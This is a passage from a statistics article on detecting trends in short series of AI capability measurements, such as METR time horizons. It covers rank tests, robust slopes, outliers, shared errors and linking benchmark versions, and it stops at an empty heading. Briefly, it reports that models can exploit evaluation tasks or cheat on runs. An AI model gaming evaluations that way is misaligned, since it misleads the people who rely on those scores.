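In one example, a survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter first, with a p-value of 0.015. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this design would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

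The effect assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the data. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers who use a significant estimate from their own study will usually overestimate the study's power, sometimes drastically. They also describe researchers using power calculated after the fact to excuse a nonsignificant result. For a new capability series, a better source is a growth rate published before the models in the series came out.

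The last five models in the worked series, for example, came out an average of 68 days apart. At METR's original doubling time of six to seven months, the horizon would rise by about 25% per model. METR's intervals correspond to a typical standard deviation of about 0.32 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of 1.4. The expected rise is therefore 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations per model, and the chance that the five measured horizons come out in perfect order is at most about one in four.

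### What to report instead of "no significant trend"

Those five models have one inversion, so the two-sided Mann–Kendall test gives a p-value of 0.083. An analyst could truthfully write that there was "no significant trend across five generations", although the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months.

An interval for the slope is much more informative. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five horizons gives a doubling time of 118 days, with a 95% interval of 76 to 257 days. This rules out a flat series if the errors are independent and normal around steady exponential growth. Another interval, which does not assume normal errors, includes every slope that the Mann–Kendall test would not reject. For these models it runs from halving every 138 days to doubling every 50 days. It is this wide because the order of five points alone can establish little about the slope.

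Another option is to report the smallest trend that the series could reliably have detected. PNNL's sampling software contains most of the method:

1. Choose a slope and a standard deviation for the noise.
2. Generate a series by adding normal errors to a straight line. For exponential growth, work with logarithms.
3. Run the Mann–Kendall test and record whether it finds a trend.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of series with a significant result estimates the power.

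PNNL's program changes the number of samples until it reaches the power the user wants. For an existing series, the analyst can instead keep the length fixed and raise the assumed slope until the test reaches that power. With five evenly spaced models and METR's typical measurement error, power reaches 80% only if the horizon roughly doubles with each model. With six, a rise of about 60% per model is enough. A report on the five-model series could then read: "The test found no significant trend, but it would probably have missed any growth slower than a doubling per generation."

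Combining several model families can make a null result harder to interpret. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and measured how unusual each model's answers were compared with the others'. Among 58 models from six major providers, later releases gave more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27 within families, p = 0.042). After controlling for model tier (small, fast models versus larger ones), Parikh reports no trend across the panel.

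Conformity could still have changed in some families. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, while the latest generation of Claude models became less so. Opposing trends can cancel out in a combined test, and a family with only five releases can show a significant trend only if its scores rise with every release or fall with every release. Reporting the size of the change in each family, with an interval, would distinguish a family that barely changed from one with too little data.

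Combining model families can also add power when they move in the same direction. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) tested 22 model versions from six families by adding up the families' Spearman correlations, giving more weight to families with more versions. The main trend had a p-value of 0.013 with this weighting, but 0.18 when every family counted equally. The difference arose because two families had only two versions each, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1, however small the change. The weighting is sensible, but a reader can trust the smaller p-value only if the researchers chose the weights before seeing the result.

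### When steep gains make up for few points

Low power matters little for time horizons measured over several years, because AI capabilities grow so fast. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by an average factor of 2.5 per model, or about 2.8 standard deviations of measurement error. Six evenly spaced models with steps of that size would show a significant trend more than 95% of the time.

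After the large jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the steps averaged only about 1.3 standard deviations. At METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, the horizon rises by one standard deviation in about two months and two in four. Five or six models are therefore fairly informative if they come out at least four months apart, but much less so if they come out every few weeks. These estimates may be a little pessimistic because the models share some of their errors.

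The reply is weaker for benchmarks with scores near 0% or 100%, and for behavioural measures such as Parikh's conformity score, which may move slowly or reverse.

Incident totals are even noisier relative to their growth. If incidents occurred independently at a steady average rate of 100 a year, chance alone would give the yearly total a standard deviation of about 10. Growth of 10% a year would therefore add only about one standard deviation each year, and it would be detectable in five annual totals only about a quarter of the time.

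## Outliers and robust estimates of the slope

The Theil–Sen slope uses the same pairs as the Mann–Kendall test but also uses the size of each difference and the time between the two dates, so it can estimate how fast a series rises. It is recommended mainly for its resistance to outliers, values far from the pattern of the rest. *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions* (2026) calls it "highly robust to outliers". With six AI models, this is only partly true, and some plausible errors move the Theil–Sen estimate further than the ordinary one.

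### The median of all pairwise slopes

Henri Theil described the estimator in 1950, and Sen (1968), in *Estimates of the Regression Coefficient Based on Kendall’s Tau*, extended it to series in which some dates coincide. If y is the measurement and t its date, then

b = median of (yⱼ − yᵢ)/(tⱼ − tᵢ), over all pairs with different dates

For exponential growth, y should be the logarithm of the measurement. With base 2, the slope b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time in days.

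The worked series has 15 pairs. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is 5.93 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. Ordered from lowest slope to highest, the pairs give a halving every 138 days (o3 to Claude Opus 4), then doublings every 188, 174, 165, 158, 151, 149, 148, 137, 116, 113, 112, 89, 71 and 50 days. The eighth slope is the median, so the Theil–Sen doubling time is 148 days.

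Ordinary linear regression, also called least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. On the same logarithms it gives 153 days. Agreement this close between the two methods is normal for real data with no obvious outlier.

The hydrology textbook *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* describes a simulation that compared the typical errors of least squares and Theil–Sen. With 36 points and normal noise, least squares was better by less than 10%. When a fifth of the noise came from a wider distribution, Theil–Sen was better by almost 20%. With only six points, the two methods did about equally well in all the noise conditions tested. So the usual argument for Theil–Sen, that it is only slightly worse when errors are normal and much better when they are not, is much weaker for a series as short as this one.

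### An interval from Kendall's distribution

The confidence interval contains every rate b that the Mann–Kendall test would not reject. If b is the true rate, subtracting b times the date from each logarithm should leave a series with no trend, and we can use the test to check whether it does. The S of this adjusted series is the number of pairwise slopes above b minus the number below it.

The confidence interval for the slope comes from counting in from both ends of the sorted list of slopes. With N slopes and a critical value k for S, it runs from slope number (N − k)/2 + 1 to slope number (N + k)/2. Six values give 15 slopes, and an S of 11 has a p-value of 0.056, so setting k = 11 gives a 94% confidence interval from the third slope to the thirteenth. For the worked series, that is a doubling time of 89 to 174 days.

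With six points, no interval of this kind has exactly 95% confidence. The next wider interval, from the second slope to the fourteenth, has 98% confidence and runs from 71 to 188 days. *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* picks the critical value whose p-value is nearest to the target, which gives the 94% interval. Tóth and Somorčík (2015), in *On a non-parametric confidence interval for the regression slope*, never go below 95%, which gives the 98% interval. An analyst should report the actual confidence level, since the label "95%" could mean either. The least-squares interval runs from 129 to 187 days, but it assumes that the errors are normal.

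Some software calculates this interval incorrectly, including mblm, an R package that computes the Theil–Sen slope. It applies a method designed for independent observations to the pairwise slopes, which are far from independent. With six points, for example, all 15 slopes are calculated from the same six observations. In simulations by Tóth and Somorčík, the package's "95%" interval contained the true slope only 85% to 87% of the time with six points, about 80% with ten, and about a quarter of the time with 200. On the worked series, this method would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 99 to 162 days.

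The error can change a conclusion. Tóth and Somorčík reanalysed a five-year Australian experiment on whether cloud seeding increases rainfall, in which the measured effect seemed to shrink over time. The package gave an interval of −0.10 to −0.015 for the yearly change, and a biology textbook printed it. The correct interval, −0.15 to 0.04, includes zero.

### Two altered series

A direct way to test robustness is to corrupt one value and see how much the estimated slope changes. The table below shows the results of changing only the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the series. One case multiplies the horizon by ten, and the other cuts it to 50 minutes.

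| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact two-sided p | Doubling time, least squares | Doubling time, Theil–Sen | 94% interval for Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes (as published) | 0.017 | 153 days | 148 days | 89 to 174 days |
| 3,200 minutes | 0.017 | 123 days | 100 days | 47 to 165 days |
| 50 minutes | 0.47 | 190 days | 165 days | from halving in 174 days to doubling in 89 |

The value of 3,200 minutes does not change the rank test's result, because the last model already had the highest horizon. The p-value for the least-squares slope rises from 0.0001 to 0.013, because one point far above the line increases the estimated scatter enough to outweigh the steeper slope.

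Surprisingly, the Theil–Sen estimate falls by 48 days, while the least-squares estimate falls by 30. An error smaller than tenfold can also have this effect. If Claude Opus 4.5 is placed at 729 minutes, the top of METR's interval, least squares gives 140 days and Theil–Sen gives 116.

When the last value is 50 minutes, the slope estimates stay reasonably close to their original values, but the rank test's p-value rises from below 0.05 to 0.47. One bad measurement at the end of a series is therefore enough to hide a strong trend.

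### Why an end point does so much damage

Each point belongs to n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Reversing the sign of one pair changes S by 2, so a single point can change S by up to 2(n − 1), or 10 in a series of six. At 50 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 still ranks above GPT-4 but below the other four models, so four pairs change sign and S falls from 13 to 5.

An outlier can do this much harm only if it is the first or last point. A spuriously high value in the middle of a series creates false falls to the later points, but these are partly offset by the rises from the earlier points. If o3 had the highest horizon of the six, S would drop only to 9, with a p-value of 0.14. The sensitivity to the last point is a problem for AI series because that point is usually the newest model, which is the hardest to measure and the one that prompted the analysis.

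The same counting explains the Theil–Sen results. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in five of the 15 slopes, so changing its value does not affect the other ten. Raising the value pushes the five slopes towards the top of the sorted list, but the median cannot rise above the eighth-smallest of the other ten, which corresponds to 89 days. Lowering the value cannot push the median below the third-smallest, which corresponds to 165 days. A wrong value for o3, in the middle, could only move the estimate between 116 and 148 days.

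The estimator is robust in that one bad value can change its estimate by only a limited amount. One bad value can change the least-squares slope by any amount, but the change is proportional to the error on the logarithmic scale, and in this series the slope changes slowly as that error grows. Least squares would give a doubling time shorter than 89 days only if the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work.

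Textbook examples tend to show Theil–Sen at its best. *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* uses the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 and 7 at seven equally spaced times. Without the 16, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. With it, Theil–Sen still gives 1, while least squares gives 1.71. Replacing the 16 with 200 raises the least-squares slope to 14.9 and leaves Theil–Sen at 1. Theil–Sen takes the median of the pairwise slopes, and the 15 that don't involve the outlier all equal 1. In METR's series the ten unaffected slopes range from a halving every 138 days to a doubling every 50 days, so a bad point can shift the median considerably.

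### How GPT-4 steadies the line

Least squares also moves slowly here because of the dates. A point's leverage measures how far its date lies from the average date, and so how strongly it can pull on the fitted line:

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)²/Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

In a straight-line fit, each point's leverage lies between 1/n and 1, and the leverages sum to 2. GPT-4, released almost two years before the next model in the series, has a leverage of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.5 has 0.31, and the others have between 0.17 and 0.22. GPT-4 largely determines the position of one end of the line, so the 2025 models can change the slope only a little. A given error in the last horizon changes the least-squares slope about seven times as much if GPT-4 is left out.

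The drawback is that an error in GPT-4's measured horizon would badly distort the least-squares estimate. If the true horizon were 35 minutes instead of 3.5, the least-squares doubling time would rise from 153 days to 352, while the Theil–Sen estimate would rise only from 148 to 158. The textbook shows the same weakness with an example of ten points, nine clustered together and one far to the right with a leverage of 0.92. Moving that one point changes the slope from 0.60 to 0.11.

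A plot of the residuals, the vertical distances from the line, does not reveal this problem, because the influential point pulls the line toward itself. In the worked series, the fitted line comes within 8% of GPT-4's horizon, closer than for any other model. But a line fitted to only the other five models predicts a horizon of about 1.1 minutes for GPT-4, less than a third of what METR measured.

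Standard warning signs can fail on short series too. The textbook's threshold for high leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of points. For a line through six points that threshold is 1, the maximum possible leverage, so no point can exceed it. Cook's distance, which combines leverage with residual size, still works here. It is about 12 for GPT-4, well above the textbook's threshold of roughly 4 for this case, and below 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the largest residual.

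Theil–Sen, by contrast, weights every pair equally. The 36 days between o3 and Claude Opus 4 count as much as the 986 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although measurement error makes a slope over 36 days almost worthless. A variant uses a weighted median, with each slope weighted by the time it spans. Its estimate is 151 days for the published series and changes little with the value of 3,200 minutes (148 days) or 50 minutes (165 days), but it depends heavily on GPT-4, because pairs that include GPT-4 carry 76% of the weight. With GPT-4 at 35 minutes, the weighted estimate is 336 days, almost as bad as least squares.

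### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to outliers by its breakdown point, the smallest share of points that, if corrupted, can move the estimate to any value. For least squares it is effectively zero, because corrupting one point is enough. For Theil–Sen in a long series it is 29.3%, or 1 − √(1/2). *Deterministic Sampling and Range Counting in Geometric Data Streams* also uses this formula for a fast approximation of the estimator.

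The formula follows from counting pairs. If a share ε of the points is bad, both points in a pair are good with probability about (1 − ε)². The median slope stays within the range of the good slopes as long as they form a majority, which requires (1 − ε)² > 1/2.

The large-sample breakdown point is misleading for a short series. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the example of the ordinary median, whose breakdown point is 50% in a very large sample but only 40% with ten values. For Theil–Sen, we can check by counting the pairs of points that include an outlier. With two outliers among seven points, 11 of the 21 pairs do, which is more than half, so the outliers can make the estimated slope arbitrarily wrong. With two among eight, only 13 of the 28 pairs do, so their effect on the estimate is limited.

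| Points | Pairs | Outliers Theil–Sen can tolerate | Outliers repeated medians can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 78 | 3 | 5 |

With three or four models, then, Theil–Sen offers no guaranteed protection against even one wild value.

The last column refers to Andrew Siegel's method of repeated medians. For each point, it takes the median of the slopes to all the other points, and then the median of those medians. Its breakdown point approaches 50% in long series. A bad point can corrupt its own median, but it contributes only one slope to each of the other medians.

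Repeated medians help little in the worked series. They give 143 days for the published values, 101 with the value of 3,200 minutes and 157 with 50 minutes, close to Theil–Sen in each case. They can do much worse when there are two errors. If the horizons of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are ten times too high, least squares gives 109 days, Theil–Sen 95 and repeated medians 50, even though two outliers are within the number that repeated medians can tolerate. The breakdown point measures protection against errors of unlimited size. An evaluator is much more likely to be wrong by a factor of two or ten, and the method with the highest breakdown point may be the least stable against errors of that size.

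### When the odd result is the news

None of these methods can show whether an outlier is a mistake. *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* warns against deleting outliers automatically, since often no error can be found and the outliers may be the most important data points. Its example is phosphorus in a Minnesota river from 1975 to 1989, where the extreme values were accurate measurements taken during floods. They increased the scatter so much that least squares found no significant trend (p = 0.43), while the rank-based test found one (p < 0.0001).

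Mistakes in AI evaluations are common enough to be worth checking for. When METR built its current suite, it removed 15 of the 170 older tasks and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily exploit the task. Scores can also be wrong because of poor elicitation, which means that the prompts and software around a model fail to bring out what it can do. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software, and two of the models scored significantly higher with the older set. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with one set and 6.0 minutes with the other.

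The size of a discrepancy gives some guidance about its cause. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. A value of 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 would be more than six times too low, which task choice or a software difference like GPT-4o's would not easily explain. It would be sensible to check for a broken run before reporting a decline.

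A value of 3,200 minutes, or 53 hours, would be suspect for another reason. No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so the figure would come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, and it is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The model's improvement could still be real. The same problem later arose with Claude Mythos Preview. A better entry would be "more than 16 hours". Entering exactly 16 hours gives a doubling time of 137 days by least squares and 116 days by Theil–Sen, and any higher value would either shorten these estimates or leave them unchanged.

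Checking the task-level results behind an estimate often helps. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because failing every task in the two-to-four-hour range lowered the fitted curve. An outlying horizon may thus come from a handful of tasks, which an evaluator can read through by hand. Reading the runs can also reveal cheating, in which case the horizon depends on whether those runs count as passes.

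### Why deleting it afterwards is unsafe

Suppose an analyst sees six points and removes one that spoils the pattern, calling it an outlier. The remaining five are in perfect order, and the test gives a p-value of 0.017. This understates the procedure's false-alarm rate. Of the 720 possible orderings of six values, 26 can be turned into a perfect rise by deleting at most one point, and another 26 into a perfect fall. With no trend, the analyst would still find a "significant" trend 7.2% of the time, more than four times the stated 1.7%.

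Even an honest analyst can end up excluding only the points that break the trend. Analysts check those points more closely, and a close check of any complicated evaluation will usually find something wrong. The points that fit the trend may have just as many faults, but nobody looks for them.

Excluding a point is defensible only when the evidence against it is independent of the fit, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. The analyst should apply the same check to every model and, if possible, correct the value instead of dropping it. METR did roughly this in January, when it re-estimated 14 models on the revised suite. If the evidence of a fault is weak, the analyst should keep the point and also report the result without it.

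### Leave-one-out tables

The most useful addition to the analysis of any short series is a table of the results with each point removed in turn. It takes a few seconds to compute, and because every point is treated the same way, the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which one looks suspicious.

| Model left out | Exact two-sided p | Least squares (days) | Theil–Sen (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
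| None | 0.017 | 153 | 148 |
| GPT-4 | 0.083 | 118 | 114 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.083 | 152 | 150 |
| o3 | 0.017 | 153 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.017 | 151 | 149 |
| GPT-5 | 0.083 | 155 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.083 | 155 | 142 |

The p-values rise to 0.083 in four rows mainly because five points with even one inversion cannot pass the test, and only removing o3 or Claude Opus 4 eliminates the inversion. The doubling times are more informative than these p-values. Removing any single model except GPT-4 changes the least-squares estimate by at most three days. Removing GPT-4 changes the period covered as well as the fit. The Theil–Sen estimate is less stable. Removing o3 shortens that doubling time by 18 days because the sorted list of slopes has a wide gap near its middle.

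The same exercise identifies the altered point in the series with the value of 3,200 minutes. The least-squares doubling time for all six models is 123 days. Leaving out any of the four middle models gives 119 to 122 days, while leaving out Claude Opus 4.5, the altered point, gives 155. Leaving out GPT-4 gives 50 days, although its value was not altered. A leave-one-out table therefore shows which points affect the estimate most, but someone still has to check whether their values are correct.

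Removing one point at a time can fail to reveal two bad points. If GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are both ten times too high, least squares gives 109 days. Removing either one raises the estimate only to 120 or 124 days, while removing both raises it to 161. Six models make only 15 pairs, so an analyst who suspects a shared fault, such as the same broken grader, can also refit the trend without each pair.

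## Measurement error, shared tasks and revised tests

Measurement errors that affect each model independently, such as bad luck, make a real trend harder to detect but do not create a false one. Errors that several models share, such as those from a broken grader, can create a false trend or hide a real one, and so can a change in the test.

### Independent errors

If the true horizon never changes and each measurement has its own symmetric error, a later value is as likely to fall below an earlier one as above it, so S averages zero. This holds even if some errors are larger than others, although the exact test's p-value is then only approximate.

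Measurement error reduces the power to detect a trend, and METR's intervals show how large the loss is. If the errors are log-normal, their standard deviation on the natural-log scale is the log of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, divided by 3.92. That gives 0.25 for o3 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4. If the two measurements are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, or 0.37. The log of the ratio of o3's measured horizon to Claude Opus 4's, 121/101, is 0.18, about half that standard deviation, so the chance that o3's true horizon is longer is about 69%. The only inversion in the worked series therefore has a 31% chance of being noise. By the same calculation, the chance that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon exceeds GPT-5's is 78%.

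If METR repeated all six measurements with new errors of this size around the published values, the new series would average 1.2 inversions. A six-model series with two or more inversions is not significant at the two-sided 5% level, so the repeat could easily fail the test. More runs of the same models would help little, because METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

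### Counting only differences larger than the error

The Mann–Kendall test gives a pair of observations the same score whether the difference between them is large or trivial. *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* modifies the test to count only differences larger than a threshold d, which can be based on known measurement error or on an expert's view of how large a difference matters. The idea arose from European blood-donation statistics, where the ordinary test had failed to confirm some clearly visible trends.

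The threshold creates an odd kind of tie. In the paper's blood-pressure example, d is 0.6, so 94.9 ties with 95.2 and 95.2 ties with 95.8, but 94.9 does not tie with 95.8. The usual correction for ties assumes separate groups of equal values, so it cannot handle this. The extended test uses a new variance estimate:

Var(S) ≈ [Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² + Σuᵢ]/3

Here uᵢ is the number of values more than d below point i, and vᵢ is the number more than d above it. Dividing the new S by the square root of this variance gives a standardised value, as in the ordinary test.

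For time horizons, the threshold should be a ratio, which is a fixed difference on the log scale. The table applies several thresholds to the worked series. The exact p-values come from counting all 720 orderings, as before.

| Smallest ratio that counts | Pairs counted | S | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 15 | 13 | 0.017 |
| 1.25 | 14 | 14 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 0.022 |
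| 2.4 | 9 | 9 | 0.050 |

A low threshold makes the evidence look stronger because it drops only the inversion, while higher thresholds also drop genuine rises. The threshold in the last row is the ratio that the scores of two equally capable models would exceed only 5% of the time, given METR's typical error. At that threshold, the variance formula and the normal curve give a p-value of 0.036 instead of 0.050. An analyst should choose the threshold, like the time unit, before looking at the scores.

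### Errors that models share

METR runs the models on the same tasks, so they share some of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. If the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 69% chance for o3 and Claude Opus 4 would rise to 75%, and the 78% chance for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would rise to 86%.

METR computes each model's interval separately, so the published intervals don't show how much error the models share. But the underlying data are public, so an analyst could draw one random set of tasks, recompute all six horizons on it, count the inversions and repeat this a thousand times. The resulting counts would reflect the shared error, which a calculation that assumes independent log-normal errors leaves out.

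Shared errors do more harm when they affect only part of the series. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in METR's data fall between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. A training method that happened to suit those tasks would raise the measured horizon of every model that used it.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's horizon, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. It succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four public research tasks that involve optimising something, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects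 how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If later models are also strong on these tasks, that will raise their horizons too.

A shared error can also hide a trend. Suppose a faulty grader on long tasks halved the measured horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 107 and 160 minutes. GPT-5 would then fall below o3, the series would have two inversions, and the p-value would rise from 0.017 to 0.056.

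Errors in the human times are also shared, and they grow with task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed task lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The result suggests that frontier horizons are about 30% too high, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

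This matters less for the long-run trend than for recent changes in it. In METR's note on limitations, the author argues that it hardly affects the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The note also reports a colleague's objection that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so a systematic error in their estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The worked series supports both points. Cutting only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% lengthens the least-squares doubling time from 153 to 158 days for all six models, and from 118 to 149 days for the five models from 2025.

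### Autocorrelation and false alarms

Autocorrelation is correlation between successive values of a series. In the simplest model, each error has a fixed correlation ρ with the one before, ρ² with the one before that, and so on.

With four models and no trend, independent errors produce a perfect order, rising or falling, 8.3% of the time. For normal errors, the rate rises to 11.9% with ρ = 0.3 and 15.0% with ρ = 0.5. In the extreme case, a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an independent step that is equally likely to go up or down, and four points are in perfect order 25% of the time. For six points, the Mann–Kendall test at the two-sided 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 1.7% if the points are independent and 18.8% if they follow a random walk.

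One remedy is to work with the effective sample size, the number of independent points that would determine the average equally well:

n* = n/(1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρᵏ), with k running from 1 to n − 1

Six points with ρ = 0.3 carry as much information as 3.6 independent points, and with ρ = 0.5 only as much as 2.6. A common correction multiplies the variance of S by n/n*, where n is the number of points and n* is the equivalent number of independent points. For the worked series, this raises the normal approximation's p-value from 0.024 to 0.08 with ρ = 0.3 and to 0.14 with ρ = 0.5.

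Another remedy, called prewhitening, subtracts the predictable part of each value before testing:

x′ₜ = xₜ − r xₜ₋₁

Here r is the correlation between successive values, estimated from the series. If the model is right, the new values have independent errors. But the first point drops out because it has no predecessor, and the slope of a real linear trend is multiplied by 1 − r. The trend also inflates the estimate of r. Six evenly spaced, error-free points on a straight line have an estimated r of 0.5, so prewhitening would remove half their slope.

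The logarithms of the six horizons have a lag-1 autocorrelation (r) of 0.20. Prewhitening leaves five values with two inversions and raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.23. This correction removes nearly all the evidence for a 91-fold rise, even though the true autocorrelation could easily be zero.

A variant removes the fitted trend first, estimates r from the residuals, prewhitens them and then adds the trend back. This fails on a six-point series for a different reason. Removing a straight line tends to put neighbouring residuals on opposite sides of zero, so six evenly spaced points with independent normal errors have an average r of −1/3 instead of 0. The estimate is also imprecise, because the standard error of r is roughly 1/√n, or 0.4, which gives a margin of about 0.8 either way. The worked series has a residual r of −0.53, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative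 correlation to a moderate positive one.

Longer AI series would not fully solve this, because these corrections assume that values are evenly spaced and that their correlation depends on their order in time. The models in the worked series are between 36 and 713 days apart, and three of the six come from Anthropic. Their errors may depend more on developer and training method than on date. Reporting the p-value for several assumed correlations, as above, is better than estimating the correlation from six points.

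Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018) make a more basic objection in *Untenable nonstationarity*, a critique of trend tests in hydrology. They argue that a test may reject its null hypothesis because the observations depend on each other rather than because there is a trend. The null hypothesis of the Mann–Kendall test assumes both no trend and no dependence, and a small p-value cannot show which assumption is wrong.

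The objection applies to the worked series. A test with a random walk as the null hypothesis keeps the sizes of the five steps between models and tries all 32 combinations of rises and falls. Two combinations give a total rise at least as large as the real one and two give a fall at least that large, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. Even five rises in a row would give 0.063, so with six points this test cannot reject a random walk at the 5% level, whatever their values.

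Few people would conclude that the growth in time horizons is an accident, but their confidence comes from evidence outside the six points. METR's longer series goes back to 2019, other benchmarks also show progress, and developers have deliberately used more computing power and better training methods. The objection is much more serious for a new behavioural measure, such as how conformist a model's answers are, because nobody has a strong reason to expect a trend in either direction.

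### When the test changes

Suppose six models are equally capable, but an evaluator tests the first three on one suite and the last three on another that gives clearly higher scores. All nine comparisons between the two groups then show a rise, and the Mann–Kendall test gives a significant upward trend in 5 of 36 such series, or 14%. The problem gets worse with more data, and the share reaches 69% with ten models, five on each suite. A switch to a harder suite can hide real progress in the same way, and changes in media coverage can distort incident counts.

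METR largely avoided this problem by re-estimating 14 models when it introduced its current suite in January 2026. It did not re-estimate all 33 models on the old suite because some were no longer available, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, and others had been far from the frontier when released. METR's trend since 2019 therefore joins the old suite's values for those three models to values from the current suite.

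Combining values from the old and new suites in one series changes the estimated slope. For the six models in the worked series, least squares gives a doubling time of 182 days on the old suite and 153 days on the new one. Using the old value of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and new values for the other five models gives 171 days, which is not the doubling time on either suite.

The new suite's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which is within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems because, as METR explains, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR had no rigid criteria for choosing the added tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

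### Linking two versions of a benchmark

Linking means finding a formula that converts scores on one test into scores on another, using models that took both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used seven models to link METR's two suites:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the doubling time does not change. Costa estimates β at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that value, a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. The old doubling time of 165 days then becomes 137 days, close to METR's 131. The change of suite may therefore explain most of the apparent increase in speed.

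The estimate is not robust, however. The same regression on the seven models that have both horizons in METR's January table gives a slope of 1.26. Costa consulted METR's data in August, after METR had corrected its fitting method, which may explain the difference. Two of the seven models are versions of GPT-4, and they are the only ones with horizons below 50 minutes. Without them the slope is 1.03, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.47. The evidence that the new suite stretches the scale therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-4, an old model.

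Costa also calculates that a link based on seven models has 80% power only for slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and a similar spread of scores. An evaluator could use fewer by choosing models from across the whole range of ability. Costa notes that the regression treats the old horizons as free of error, which they are not.

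The choice of scale can matter even more than the number of models. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. On the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.98, so MMLU-Pro looks harder by a constant amount. The slope is 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning, so no scale can show that the two tests measure the same ability.

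These problems would be less serious if several organisations tracked the same models independently. In Costa's collection, 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, software and a fitting method, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results are as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally.

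Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and the 73% describes only the 62 models and the records that Costa selected. The project began as an attempt to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. That aim probably made METR's long series especially prominent, though only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Even so, public debate about AI progress clearly depends on METR.

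METR's November 2026 update added tasks, so its results also need to be linked to earlier ones. A 2025 series extended with horizons from the updated task set should include several models measured on both the old and updated sets.

### Corrections to the fitting method

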